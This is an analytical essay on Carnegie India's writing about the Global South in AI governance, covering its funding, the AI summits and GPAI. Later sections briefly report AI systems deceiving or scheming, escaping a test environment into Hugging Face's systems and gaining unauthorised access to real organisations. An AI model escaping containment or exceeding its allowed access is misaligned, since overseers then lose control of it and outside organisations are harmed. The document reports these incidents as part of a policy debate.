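# Carnegie India on AI and the Global South in global AI governance

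## Carnegie India, the Global South and the forums where AI rules are discussed

Carnegie India is a policy research centre in New Delhi and part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington, DC. Since 2023 its authors have published essays on how governments should cooperate on artificial intelligence. They argue, broadly, that international AI governance should reflect what developing countries need, including access to the technology. The essays address the diplomacy around governments' international AI meetings in those years, several of which India hosted or chaired. The centre works closely with the Indian government, so it helps to know who the authors are, who funds the centre and what it does with India's foreign ministry.

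### The centre and its authors

The Carnegie Endowment (2016) announced Carnegie India as its sixth international centre, to open that April with local experts as its staff and leaders. Carnegie India now divides its work into technology and society, political economy, and security studies. The AI essays belong to the Technology and Society programme, which covers five areas:

- data governance and privacy
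- strategic technologies, including semiconductors and defence
- emerging technologies, such as AI and biosafety
- digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build services
- strategic partnerships, such as India's technology initiatives with the United States and the European Union

AI is therefore one of many subjects, and most of the others concern development and diplomacy. This partly explains why the essays focus more on who gets to use AI than on how to make a model safe.

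Rudra Chaudhuri, one of the authors, ran the centre for most of its existence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India* (2018) named him to succeed C. Raja Mohan. He has since left the post, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) named Mukherjee, a former Indian army officer and a scholar of civil-military relations, to take charge in July 2026. Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States, was to hold a leadership role in the interim.

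Amlan Mohanty, a nonresident fellow, writes on AI policy. Konark Bhandari is a fellow in the Technology and Society programme. Shatakratu Sahu, Upasana Sharma, Nidhi Singh and Tejas Bharadwaj also wrote on the subject for the centre. Rahul Matthan, a co-author from outside the centre, is a partner at the law firm Trilegal and wrote *The Third Way*, a book on India's digital infrastructure. According to the programme of Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), the book proposes embedding regulatory principles in the code of the digital systems they govern. So Matthan already advocated the Indian model when he joined the debate on AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI).

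### A conference with two hosts

The centre's best-known activity is the Global Technology Summit, a conference it runs with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Carnegie India (2025) counted 2,002 in-person attendees and 98 speakers at the ninth edition, in April 2025. The tenth took place in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, gave the inaugural address in 2023 and 2025. He spoke again in 2026 and said that AI would reshape the global order (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026).

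Both hosts treat the event as their own. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) describes it as "Carnegie India's flagship event", while IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), a wire story that drew on an official statement, calls it India's "flagship geo-technology dialogue".

The guest list extends well beyond the Indian government. In 2023 it included the American deputy national security adviser, the UN's head of disarmament, Kenya's data commissioner and a minister from Sierra Leone. Five Indian ministers and two senior officials of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party also spoke or sent messages that year, but the programme lists nobody from an opposition party.

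Some of the cooperation takes place in private. At the 2025 edition, the centre held off-the-record sessions, including one to brainstorm for the global AI summit that India was preparing to host. That December, it again worked with the ministry to run a smaller conference. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes this conference as an official pre-summit event. The centre therefore helped prepare the diplomacy that its authors comment on.

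### Money and independence

The Carnegie Endowment lists its donors each year by donation range, without exact sums. Its *2024 Annual Report* covers cash received between July 2023 and June 2024, and eighteen entries name Carnegie India as the recipient.

| Band | Donors to Carnegie India |
|---|---|
| $250,000 to $549,999 | Tata Education and Development Trust |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Chandra Kant Birla, Sunil Bharti Mittal, Sunil Kant Munjal |
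| $25,000 to $99,999 | India's Ministry of External Affairs, Nandan Nilekani, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, and the Indian companies of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce |
| $5,000 to $24,999 | Two Amazon companies, LinkedIn, Qualcomm, SAP, Shriram Value Services, WM Global Technology Services |

The bands add up to between $760,000 and $2.2 million. The ministry's share is between about 1 and 12 percent, so the centre is not funded mainly by the government, at least not directly. Nine of the entries are units of technology companies such as Google and Amazon. Together they gave at least $125,000, more than the most the ministry could have given.

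Nilekani was the founding chairman of the authority behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and gave keynote addresses at the summit in 2023 and 2025. So a central figure in India's digital infrastructure helps to fund a centre whose authors recommend that infrastructure to other countries.

Companies also pay for the conference itself. Eleven sponsored it in 2025, alongside Tata Trusts, and at least ten of the eleven had speakers on the programme. Mohanty moderated a panel there on the promise of AI, and four of its seven speakers worked for sponsors.

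The Carnegie Endowment does have a written policy on donor influence. *Support Carnegie* bars donors from approving drafts in advance and from influencing findings or the choice of project participants. The 2024 report adds that the Endowment accepts money only from governments of liberal democracies whose interests match its own, and that it relies on outside judges, including the Economist and Freedom House, to determine which countries qualify. The ministry's gift is in slight tension with that test because Freedom House lowered India's rating from "free" to "partly free" in 2021. The policy also has no clause on co-hosts, and the ministry is both a donor and a co-host.

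Any influence from this tie is probably indirect, and none of this is evidence that an official ever changed a line in an essay. Carnegie India has good reason to stay on friendly terms with a ministry that shares its main event, and scholars who help officials design initiatives may come to see the options as officials do. According to the 2024 report, Carnegie India's scholars helped the Indian and American governments develop Bio-X, a biotechnology initiative. An essay's praise for an Indian programme, or its account of how well the programme worked, therefore needs support from someone without a stake in it. Criticism of the government from the same scholars carries more weight on its own, because it could strain the relationship.

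The centre answers such worries with a standard notice that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views in a text belong to its author. This rule is workable for the signed essays, since an essay by Mohanty gives only Mohanty's opinion and a colleague may disagree with it in print.

The rule is harder to apply to what the centre publishes under its own name. Its report on the 2025 summit has a chapter of recommendations that, by its account, emerged from the discussions. One of them presents India as unusually well placed to lead the way towards AI governance built around the Global South. The sentence is not attributed to any individual. It may record what participants said, but a reader could easily take it for the centre's own view.

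### Who speaks for the Global South

"Global South" is a loose political term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It has little to do with latitude, since all of India lies north of the equator and Australia counts as part of the rich North. No treaty or official body defines the group's membership, and writers also use "developing countries", "low and middle-income countries" or "Majority World" for roughly the same states. Usage varies even inside the Endowment. The 2024 report's summary begins with "the so-called Global South", whereas Carnegie India's announcement of the 2026 summit describes India as cementing "its position as a leading voice in the Global South".

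The second phrase assumes that India speaks for other developing countries, which is disputed. Those countries never chose India to do so, and China makes a similar claim for itself. India did not invite China when it began holding its Voice of Global South summits in 2023.

India's interests also differ from those of other countries in the Global South. It has a large software industry, its own digital systems and a close technology partnership with the United States. At the 2025 summit, participants in an Indian-American session on AI infrastructure recommended that Washington ease its caps on how many advanced chips India could buy. An exception for India would not by itself help Malawi or the Dominican Republic. At the same event, Jaishankar said that partnerships with Western economies offered India more room for growth than those with countries to its east.

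Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) lists the speakers for two relevant panels. The panel on how countries adopt digital public infrastructure had officials or executives from the Dominican Republic, Malawi, Uganda and Nigeria, and the head of a Moroccan foundation. The panel on India's coming AI summit had an Indian official, a Meta executive, the French digital ambassador and a vice-chair of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Other developing countries were thus well represented as users of a model that India promotes, but had no speaker in the session about the agenda for AI. One conference programme proves little about Indian diplomacy, but this one shows how India can end up as the only country representing the Global South when the subject is AI.

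India's claim to speak for smaller countries has some merit. These countries rarely get a hearing on technology policy, and a state of India's size can raise their concerns in forums they cannot join. It has sometimes helped others gain membership, as when the African Union became a full member of the G20 in 2023 under India's presidency. India also has practical experience of running digital services for a very large and mostly poor population, which no Western government can offer. Its claim is most convincing when its proposal would give other countries something they have asked for, and least convincing when only India would gain.

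### The forums

Several bodies with different members discuss AI rules. One is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body founded in 2020, which India chaired in 2024. In July 2024, GPAI combined its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.

The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote DPI as an approach other countries could adopt.

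Every state has a seat at the United Nations, which gives the UN the strongest claim to legitimacy but makes agreement slow. In September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text with a chapter on AI. A year later, it set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on AI governance. Endowment scholars advised on basing scientific assessments of AI at the UN, though the 2024 report lists that work separately from Carnegie India's.

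The most visible forum is a series of AI summits that has no permanent organisation behind it:

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** Britain hosted the first, on the safety of the most advanced models.
- **Seoul, May 2024.** South Korea and Britain kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion.
- **Paris, February 2025.** France hosted with India as co-host and widened the subject to public interest AI, the future of work and innovation. About sixty countries signed the closing statement, among them India and China; the United States did not.
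- **New Delhi, February 2026.** India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in a Global South country.

G20 and summit declarations are not legally binding. They influence discussions by setting the vocabulary and the agenda, and the host has a large say in both. For example, the title of the first summit used the word "safety", and the title of the fourth used "impact" instead.

### Frontier AI and compute

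Much of the disagreement in these forums involves two technical terms. The first, frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is no longer one in 2026. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. The Bletchley summit was mainly about the dangers such models might pose.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Training a large model takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Running it takes fewer chips at any one moment, but every use requires more compute. A country that never trains a frontier model still needs compute, at home or from a foreign cloud company, for its hospitals and schools to use AI every day.

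A government can also withhold compute, because few companies make the best chips and the United States restricts their export. The panel on digital sovereignty at the December 2026 summit discussed this dependence. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reports that Kishore Balaji of IBM India argued on the panel that a fully sovereign set of technologies "may not be possible or even necessary". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former president of the Endowment who now works for the AI company Anthropic, insisted on the same panel that India belonged in the debate. He also wanted democracies to remain among the leaders in AI, and accepted that this might at times require export controls. Twenty months earlier, participants at the same conference had asked the United States to loosen those controls for India.

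## The argument that AI governance should start from developing countries' priorities

Three short Carnegie India essays, published between November 2023 and March 2024, make the case for putting development first. *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann 2023) preceded the December 2023 Global Technology Summit, which Upasana Sharma helped to organise. Shreya Ramann was a lawyer at Trilegal, Rahul Matthan's firm. The two later essays draw on what speakers said at the summit. *India's AI Strategy* (Mohanty and Sahu 2024) examines India's own policy, and *Why We Need a Global AI Compact* (Mohanty 2024) proposes an international agreement.

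Taken together, the essays contain an argument with four premises:

- Developing countries mainly want AI's benefits, while many rich countries concentrate on its risks.
- The North holds most of the compute and data and writes most of the rules.
- Imported rules, export controls and licensing could hold development back.
- India can offer a framework that suits developing countries better.

No single essay sets out all four, and the authors qualify several of them.

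### Benefits and risks

The first premise comes from the conference. Mohanty reports that representatives of the Global South felt others were overlooking their needs and feared a wider digital divide. He cites no survey or voting record, and a meeting co-hosted by India's foreign ministry is weak evidence of what more than a hundred governments want. Still, a country short of doctors plausibly cares more about a diagnostic tool than about a hypothetical loss of control over AI.

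The declarations governments have signed give a more mixed picture. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. Six months later, ministers from 27 countries, again including India, Kenya and Nigeria, signed a more specific statement in Seoul, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that frontier models might help someone make biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Signing such a text is easy, but these signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that only rich countries were interested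 in these risks.

Rich countries have also moved towards putting AI's benefits first. In his chapter of *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection on the AI Impact Summit (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), Tejas Bharadwaj recalls that the American vice president used the Paris summit to urge a shift towards opportunity. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States remodelled its own institute in June 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act, partly to cut bureaucracy. The premise was a fair description of late 2023, but by 2025 the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, was itself arguing for benefits first.

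Mohanty and Sahu state the premise most sharply in the last lines of their essay, where they write that the Global South does not want "the developed world's obsession with 'existential risk'" to slow its progress. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yet they also recommend that India govern AI "through the prism of risk and safety", and they approve of its minister's warning at Bletchley against letting innovation get ahead of regulation. They object to the focus on existential risk, but they want India to take other risks, such as deepfakes and misinformation, more seriously than it did.

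### Who holds the resources and writes the rules

Mohanty argues that access to compute determines who profits from AI, and that a few corporations, mostly Western, control the chips, skilled labour and large cloud services. India's finance ministry later took a similar view in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, an Economic Survey chapter that describes the AI frontier as "highly concentrated" among firms with the money and political access to build large infrastructure. Adarsh Ranjan, in Singh and colleagues' collection, writes that India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of its data centre capacity. The capacity figure covers all data centres, so it is only a rough guide to AI compute.

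The claim that power over AI is concentrated is therefore well supported, but "the North" is a poor name for where that power lies. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), the host, Nidhi Singh, referred to "a small number of countries" controlling the most capable models. Her guest Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who led the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, corrected her to "Two countries", meaning the United States and China. Most of Europe, like India, is not in that group, and China calls itself a developing country. Ravindran advised India to try to join the two if it can, and not only negotiate for access. That may be sensible for India, but it would not help smaller countries that cannot do the same.

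Sharma and Ramann complain that data from the North skews AI models, and Mohanty and Sahu say that a shortage of structured data in Indian languages leads to bias. Somebody has to collect and digitise data in the missing languages, since redistributing existing data would not fill the gap. Sharma and Ramann suggest that populous countries could build large AI databases, but warn that many of these countries lack strong data protection, which makes misuse more likely.

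Sharma and Ramann identify three main approaches to AI rules, led by the United States, the EU and China. They count only four Global South countries among the 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). But they place Brazil with the EU and Canada among those leaning towards strict legislation. So Brazil, one of the largest developing countries, was considering the kind of law that outsiders might impose under the argument's third premise.

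### Rules, controls and licences

Mohanty mentions export controls, licensing and imported rules together, but they work differently. An export control lets a foreign government withhold a chip, and the buyer can do little about it. This worry is well founded for India, given the American caps on its chip purchases. An imported rule takes effect in a country only if that country adopts it or a foreign company applies its own country's standards everywhere. Mohanty names no country whose start-ups have been hurt by imported rules, so this part of the premise remains a prediction.

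A government can impose licensing burdens on its own developers without Western influence. Pattanaik (2026) recalls in *From Guidelines to Law* that in March 2024, the month of Mohanty's essay, India's IT ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models. The ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after an industry backlash.

Mohanty and Sahu's recommendations also resemble foreign rules more than their complaint suggests. They want India to adopt a risk-based classification, define the different companies involved in an AI product, and set liability rules with some protection for intermediaries. The EU's AI Act also sorts uses by risk. Imported rules may not fit local conditions, which is a better objection to them, but that has to be shown rule by rule.

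### India's alternative

The fourth premise receives the most candid discussion. Sharma and Ramann say that India "could" introduce a framework suited to the Global South, but add that it had yet to take a stance on AI governance and had relatively limited capacity for AI infrastructure. They advise it to define its own approach before helping to write common rules. Mohanty and Sahu see "immense value" for developing countries in India's welfare-based approach, but they find no coherent strategy for regulating AI and describe the response to deepfakes as ad hoc advisories and legal threats. In early 2024, then, India could offer other countries experience with digital services, including DPI, but hardly a model of AI regulation.

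India has more to offer now. A committee under Ravindran drafted national AI governance guidelines, which the government released shortly before the 2026 summit. They combine broad principles with technical safeguards, self-regulation and incident reporting. His summit working group then used some of the same principles in a guidance note for other countries, which 22 countries endorsed. Ravindran describes the note as a list of issues that a national policy should address, and says that almost none of its supporters would have backed a prescriptive text. The note is useful but modest. Ravindran also doubts that a universal policy guideline is feasible, which counts against the idea of one alternative framework for the Global South.

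### The global AI compact

Mohanty wanted to turn these concerns into an agreement among governments. He gives it five intended outcomes:

- **Common standards**, including a shared definition of foundation models, safety benchmarks and a neutral international body to update them.
- **Ethical principles**, such as fairness and transparency, in national frameworks for responsible AI.
- **Open research** and cooperation across borders.
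- **Equitable access** to AI infrastructure and other critical resources.
- **Workforce training** for an economy that uses AI.

Mohanty does not oppose safety rules. He expects governments to agree on both near-term and long-term risks to humanity, and would divide the work among the G20, GPAI and technical standards bodies.

The compact is in some tension with the complaint that inspired it. Mohanty objects to Western rules that ignore cultural context, yet wants ethical principles to apply regardless of a government's political and social values. He might reply that rules are fairer when everyone has helped to write them, which is the most persuasive part of his case. But that depends on broad participation in the drafting, and he says little about how a small state would prevail over the countries that own the chips.

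The neutral standards body looks furthest from being created. In 2026, Bharadwaj saw little appetite for a global watchdog and noted that the United States had rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. As a smaller step, he suggests a research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do so themselves.

### What governments signed in New Delhi

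The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 gave India the chance to put development first. In the introduction to the collection, Singh concludes that the summit established development outcomes as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation" and that they are no longer treated as matters to address after safety. Her main evidence is the breadth of support for the final declaration. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, endorsed it, as did China and Russia.

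Bharadwaj measures the change by counting references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations. His counts and the collection's signatory numbers need some correction. The last column below gives official figures, except for Paris, where it gives the total Business Standard (2025) reported after the summit. IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

| Summit | References counted by Bharadwaj | Signatories in the collection | Signatories elsewhere |
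|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 9 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 57 countries in one place, 58 in another | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 92 countries, the EU and IFAD | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |

The exact phrase "AI safety" appears four times in the Bletchley text. Bharadwaj's count of 15 matches the total for "safe" and "safety" together. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the phrase appears seven times, and the count reaches 14 only if "safe", "safeguards" and the title are included. Measured by the exact phrase, attention to safety rose between the first two summits.

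Bharadwaj is right about the end point. The declaration published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Even the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI".

The errors in the signatory numbers are small, but one omission matters. The collection's table lists India as absent from Seoul, which is true of the leaders' declaration, but leaves out the next day's ministerial statement, in which India accepted the most detailed language on frontier risk in any of these texts. For New Delhi, Bharadwaj seems to have counted the EU and IFAD twice. The total also kept rising after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later, and the ministry's list has 92.

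Singh has good grounds for saying that development can be the theme of a global AI summit. Her further claim, that a Global South country set terms which others accepted, is weaker, because the declaration required so little of its signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and for most of the summit's initiatives the signatories merely "take note". A government that rejects global AI governance could sign it without changing anything. The text also never mentions the Global South or developing countries, although the Bletchley Declaration does mention developing countries. Twelve African states endorsed the summit declaration, compared with all 27 members of the EU. Nigeria, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on the list, and neither is South Africa.

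Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, separately signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, they can choose their own tools and methods for the second commitment. Neither commitment directly addresses dangerous capabilities, unlike the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul, though better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal failures that English tests miss. Ravindran says that the organisers kept the guarantees light and that two companies still declined to sign.

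### The dispute over safety

The main objection to putting development first is that the risks of frontier models extend beyond the countries that build them. A hospital in Lagos or Lucknow may run the same software as one in London, often with fewer people to repair it after a cyberattack. A pathogen designed with AI's help would spread through poor countries too. Developing countries therefore have a direct interest in how frontier AI develops, and they lose one of their few chances to influence it when a summit drops the subject.

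Singh and Ravindran recorded their podcast partly to answer this criticism, which Singh attributes to Western media. Ravindran argues that focusing only on safety would have been counterproductive at a summit in the Global South, where AI could improve basic health care, schools and public services. He says that opening with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" would have been the wrong way to frame the discussion. He adds that trust is broader than safety, since people must also see a system as safe before they use it. As evidence that the summit did not neglect safety, he cites the guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, a planned library of tests and good practice for places with little money or data.

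Part of this reply is convincing. A health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know whether the tool works in the local language, and the earlier summits had little to offer on that. Other parts are weaker. Ravindran gives no source for his tiny probability, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is right. According to the episode's summary, more than 60 percent of the summit's events focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", but in the transcript his estimate also includes events on access. The Trusted AI Commons did not receive enough money for development work. Ravindran was also defending his own working group, and Singh had rejected the criticism before Ravindran spoke.

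Discussing events after the summit, Singh notes that models had begun to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, which would have seemed speculative a year earlier. Ravindran calls this alarming if countries are complacent, but expects defenders to adapt by using the same models to repair their code. He says India's difficulty is that it must rely on someone else's frontier model to do so. In this case, safety depends on access, because a country without the model is more exposed to attack.

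Singh and Cuéllar (2026) had discussed the same shift two months earlier in *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*. Cuéllar, then still the Endowment's president, called the move towards opportunity "predictable and reasonable". The episode notes record his view that the world does not take loss of control seriously enough, given early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent. He answered the complaint that summits produce unenforced declarations and promises that companies quietly abandon by saying that progress often looks messy from the inside, and cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But that treaty has binding limits and trade restrictions, and no AI summit has come close to agreeing on either.

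The New Delhi declaration also leaves out human rights. It does not contain the word "rights", whereas the Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights three times. Pattanaik shows why this matters in India, although he is criticising Indian law, not the summit. In the state of Telangana, a computer system for checking welfare claims confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and she lost her subsidised rice. Thousands of families lost benefits and had to prove that they were poor. No law required an official to recheck the decisions. The harm came from automating public services, the kind of use that a development-first agenda promotes, so "benefits first" is a sound principle only if people can challenge the system when it fails them.

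### The calls to slow down and a possible Indian law

In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called for a coordinated slowdown and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Concern among the people building the technology complicates the argument, because it makes frontier risk harder to dismiss as a preoccupation of rich-country officials.

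Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi that month. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) criticises them for endorsing access and safety without proposing any restraint on frontier development. He notes that OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic had recently found three cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. He wants India to press for a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies, and insists that the pause must not protect the lead of American and Chinese firms.

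His proposal keeps Carnegie India's argument about who gets to decide but drops the claim that frontier risk is a distraction. It is easy to accept the first without the second. A slowdown at the frontier would not take existing models away from clinics or schools, and it might give other countries time to catch up. But it would hurt those countries if it came with tighter limits on chips or access to models, so they have good reason to want a say in its terms.

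Indian opinion is divided. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern for a country that is not developing the most advanced AI. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column published the same day, argued that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Two weeks earlier, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) had urged the government to shape AI safety through legislation and set an example for emerging economies.

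Such a law is now possible. Pattanaik reports that the IT ministry saw no need for one in November 2025, but that by July 2026 its most senior official thought the time had "probably" come. India already requires labels on deepfakes, under rules that the ministry issued without a vote in Parliament. A statute would define Sharma and Ramann's alternative framework, as they asked in 2023, and other governments could copy the parts that suit them. It would also test the claim that developing countries prefer light regulation. Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes and hold the state to the same standard as business.

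## Access to AI resources: India's GPAI chairmanship and the New Delhi declaration

Equitable access to AI infrastructure was one of the five outcomes Mohanty wanted from a global compact. India had put the same idea to other governments in GPAI three months before he published the proposal.

India hosted two GPAI ministerial meetings in New Delhi, and ministers adopted a declaration at each. The first was in December 2023, when Japan was Lead Chair and India was the incoming chair. The second was in July 2024, when India was Lead Chair. The AI Impact Summit's 2026 declaration was also made in New Delhi, but it came from a different group of countries.

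Shortly before the December 2023 meeting, Sharma and Ramann asked India to use its chairmanship to highlight the need for responsible and inclusive AI systems for the Global South. The request was modest, as it did not include chips or money. India was about to lead a body with few developing countries. Sharma and Ramann counted four Global South countries among GPAI's 29 members but did not name them. Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal make five, so the two may have left out Mexico, which also belongs to the OECD.

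### What ministers agreed in December 2023

Two of the fourteen paragraphs in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) deal with access to resources. In paragraph 6, ministers acknowledge the need for equitable access, "which must be considered, accounted for, or addressed". A government could meet that standard by considering the matter without acting on it.

Paragraph 7 contains India's own idea, "collaborative AI", meaning projects that widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems). The ministers "support the intention of India" to promote such projects but do not commit to providing any of these resources. They add that any sharing must comply with intellectual property and data protection law. This condition could exclude a lot, since companies own many of the best models and datasets.

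Paragraph 8 of the declaration supports the development of skills, infrastructure and risk management, "including among low and middle-income countries". Paragraph 9 makes sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI, covering issues including drought, flooding and the inclusion of farm workers. This was the most specific gain for developing countries, where a much larger share of people work in farming.

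Ministers also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" (paragraph 13) and to pursue a more diverse membership, with a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries (paragraph 14).

The declaration is a statement of support, with no funds, deadlines or named projects. It mentions neither the Global South nor DPI, which India had promoted at the G20 three months earlier.

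### Two generous readings

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, told reporters that day that members had agreed to focus on including countries from the Global South and on making the benefits of AI available to people there, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Paragraphs 8 and 14 of the declaration partly support his account, if "low and middle-income countries" means the Global South. But the ministers had only endorsed capacity-building and reaffirmed a goal for membership. Chandrasekhar also spoke of AI applications in healthcare, which the declaration does not cover.

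Reporters had little chance to check the declaration's contents because the text was not yet public, as Jain (2023) noted in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*. She reported a plan for a task force to work out principles for regulating AI over the following months, which does not appear in the declaration either. She also reported that Senegal had gained a place on GPAI's steering committee.

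Writing two months later, when the text was available, Mohanty and Sahu said member states had agreed to promote equitable access to AI resources "for the developing world". Paragraph 7 is narrower, because it describes collaborative AI as a partnership "among GPAI Members", most of which are rich. Senegal, as a member, could ask for help under this paragraph, but Malawi, which is not a member, could not. Developing countries outside GPAI are covered only by paragraph 8, which is about building capacity, not sharing chips or data.

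Mohanty and Sahu's own suggestion for using collaborative AI is also about India. They want India to share data with other countries so that AI models represent Indian culture. The aim is reasonable, but the suggestion would do little for a country with fewer resources to trade.

The promise to widen GPAI's membership was important because the difference between the text and these readings would have mattered less if GPAI had admitted many more developing countries.

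### The merger with the OECD's AI work

In July 2024, ministers announced an "integrated partnership" with the OECD in the declaration that GPAI (2024) adopted in New Delhi. The partnership brought all OECD members and GPAI countries together under the GPAI name, with the OECD's AI principles as their common basis, and combined the two organisations' expert groups. Every member would participate equally, whether or not it belonged to the OECD, and existing members would admit new ones by consensus.

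Ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's independence only seven months before the July declaration, which refers to that promise three paragraphs before announcing the merger. GPAI kept its name, which ministers had to confirm in Belgrade that December "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

Equal footing was a real gain for India. Although not an OECD member, it now had a full say in AI work that the OECD had run largely for its own members. The effect on wider membership was smaller. The table counts only countries, so it leaves out the European Union, which also takes part. The later figures come from the OECD, including the member list in its *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

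| Date | Countries | Outside the OECD | In Latin America | In Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 28 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| July 2024, after the merger | 44 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Since February 2026 | 46 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The merger added sixteen countries. Thirteen were European, and the other three were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, which joined because they already belonged to the OECD. Latin America, Africa and India together had five of the 28 members before the merger and now have eight of 46, almost the same share. Senegal is still the only African member, and there are no low-income members.

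GPAI has admitted two countries since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich. GPAI (2026) issued a statement after its February meeting in New Delhi. In it, the co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, presented these admissions as a sign of momentum and reported that members considered the merger a success. They called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective, but did not repeat the focus on low and middle-income countries.

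The entry conditions may explain part of this. According to the OECD, an applicant must adhere to the organisation's AI principles, show an active role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small even for a poor government, but a country with few AI specialists may struggle to spare them. The conditions on principles and human rights seem to be less of an obstacle, since Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, met them. Under the consensus rule, any member can also block an application.

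There is no sign that GPAI turned any poor country away. Few may have applied, perhaps because such countries already have a seat at the UN. So the merger did not clearly hinder wider membership, but it made GPAI larger without making it much more representative.

The July 2024 summit shows how little changed. Its report (GPAI, 2024) describes a round table on the Global South with officials from Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Sri Lanka. S. Krishnan, the most senior official in India's IT ministry, called at the round table for more Global South countries to join GPAI. Brazil and Senegal were already members, and none of the other seven has joined since.

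According to the same report, the visitors appreciated India's efforts to represent the Global South. Namibia's high commissioner still called for a new organisation dedicated to AI in the Global South, which suggests he did not think GPAI was enough.

### What became of collaborative AI

The idea does not seem to have produced an identifiable project. The July summit had a session called "Collaborative AI on Global Partnership". According to NDTV's *India Gives The Voice To Global South On AI Global Forums*, India's IT ministry said the session was meant to identify ways of overcoming the global AI divide. The summit report lists thirteen speakers, including Indian officials, executives from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, and Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India. It records no budget, recipient country or agreed project.

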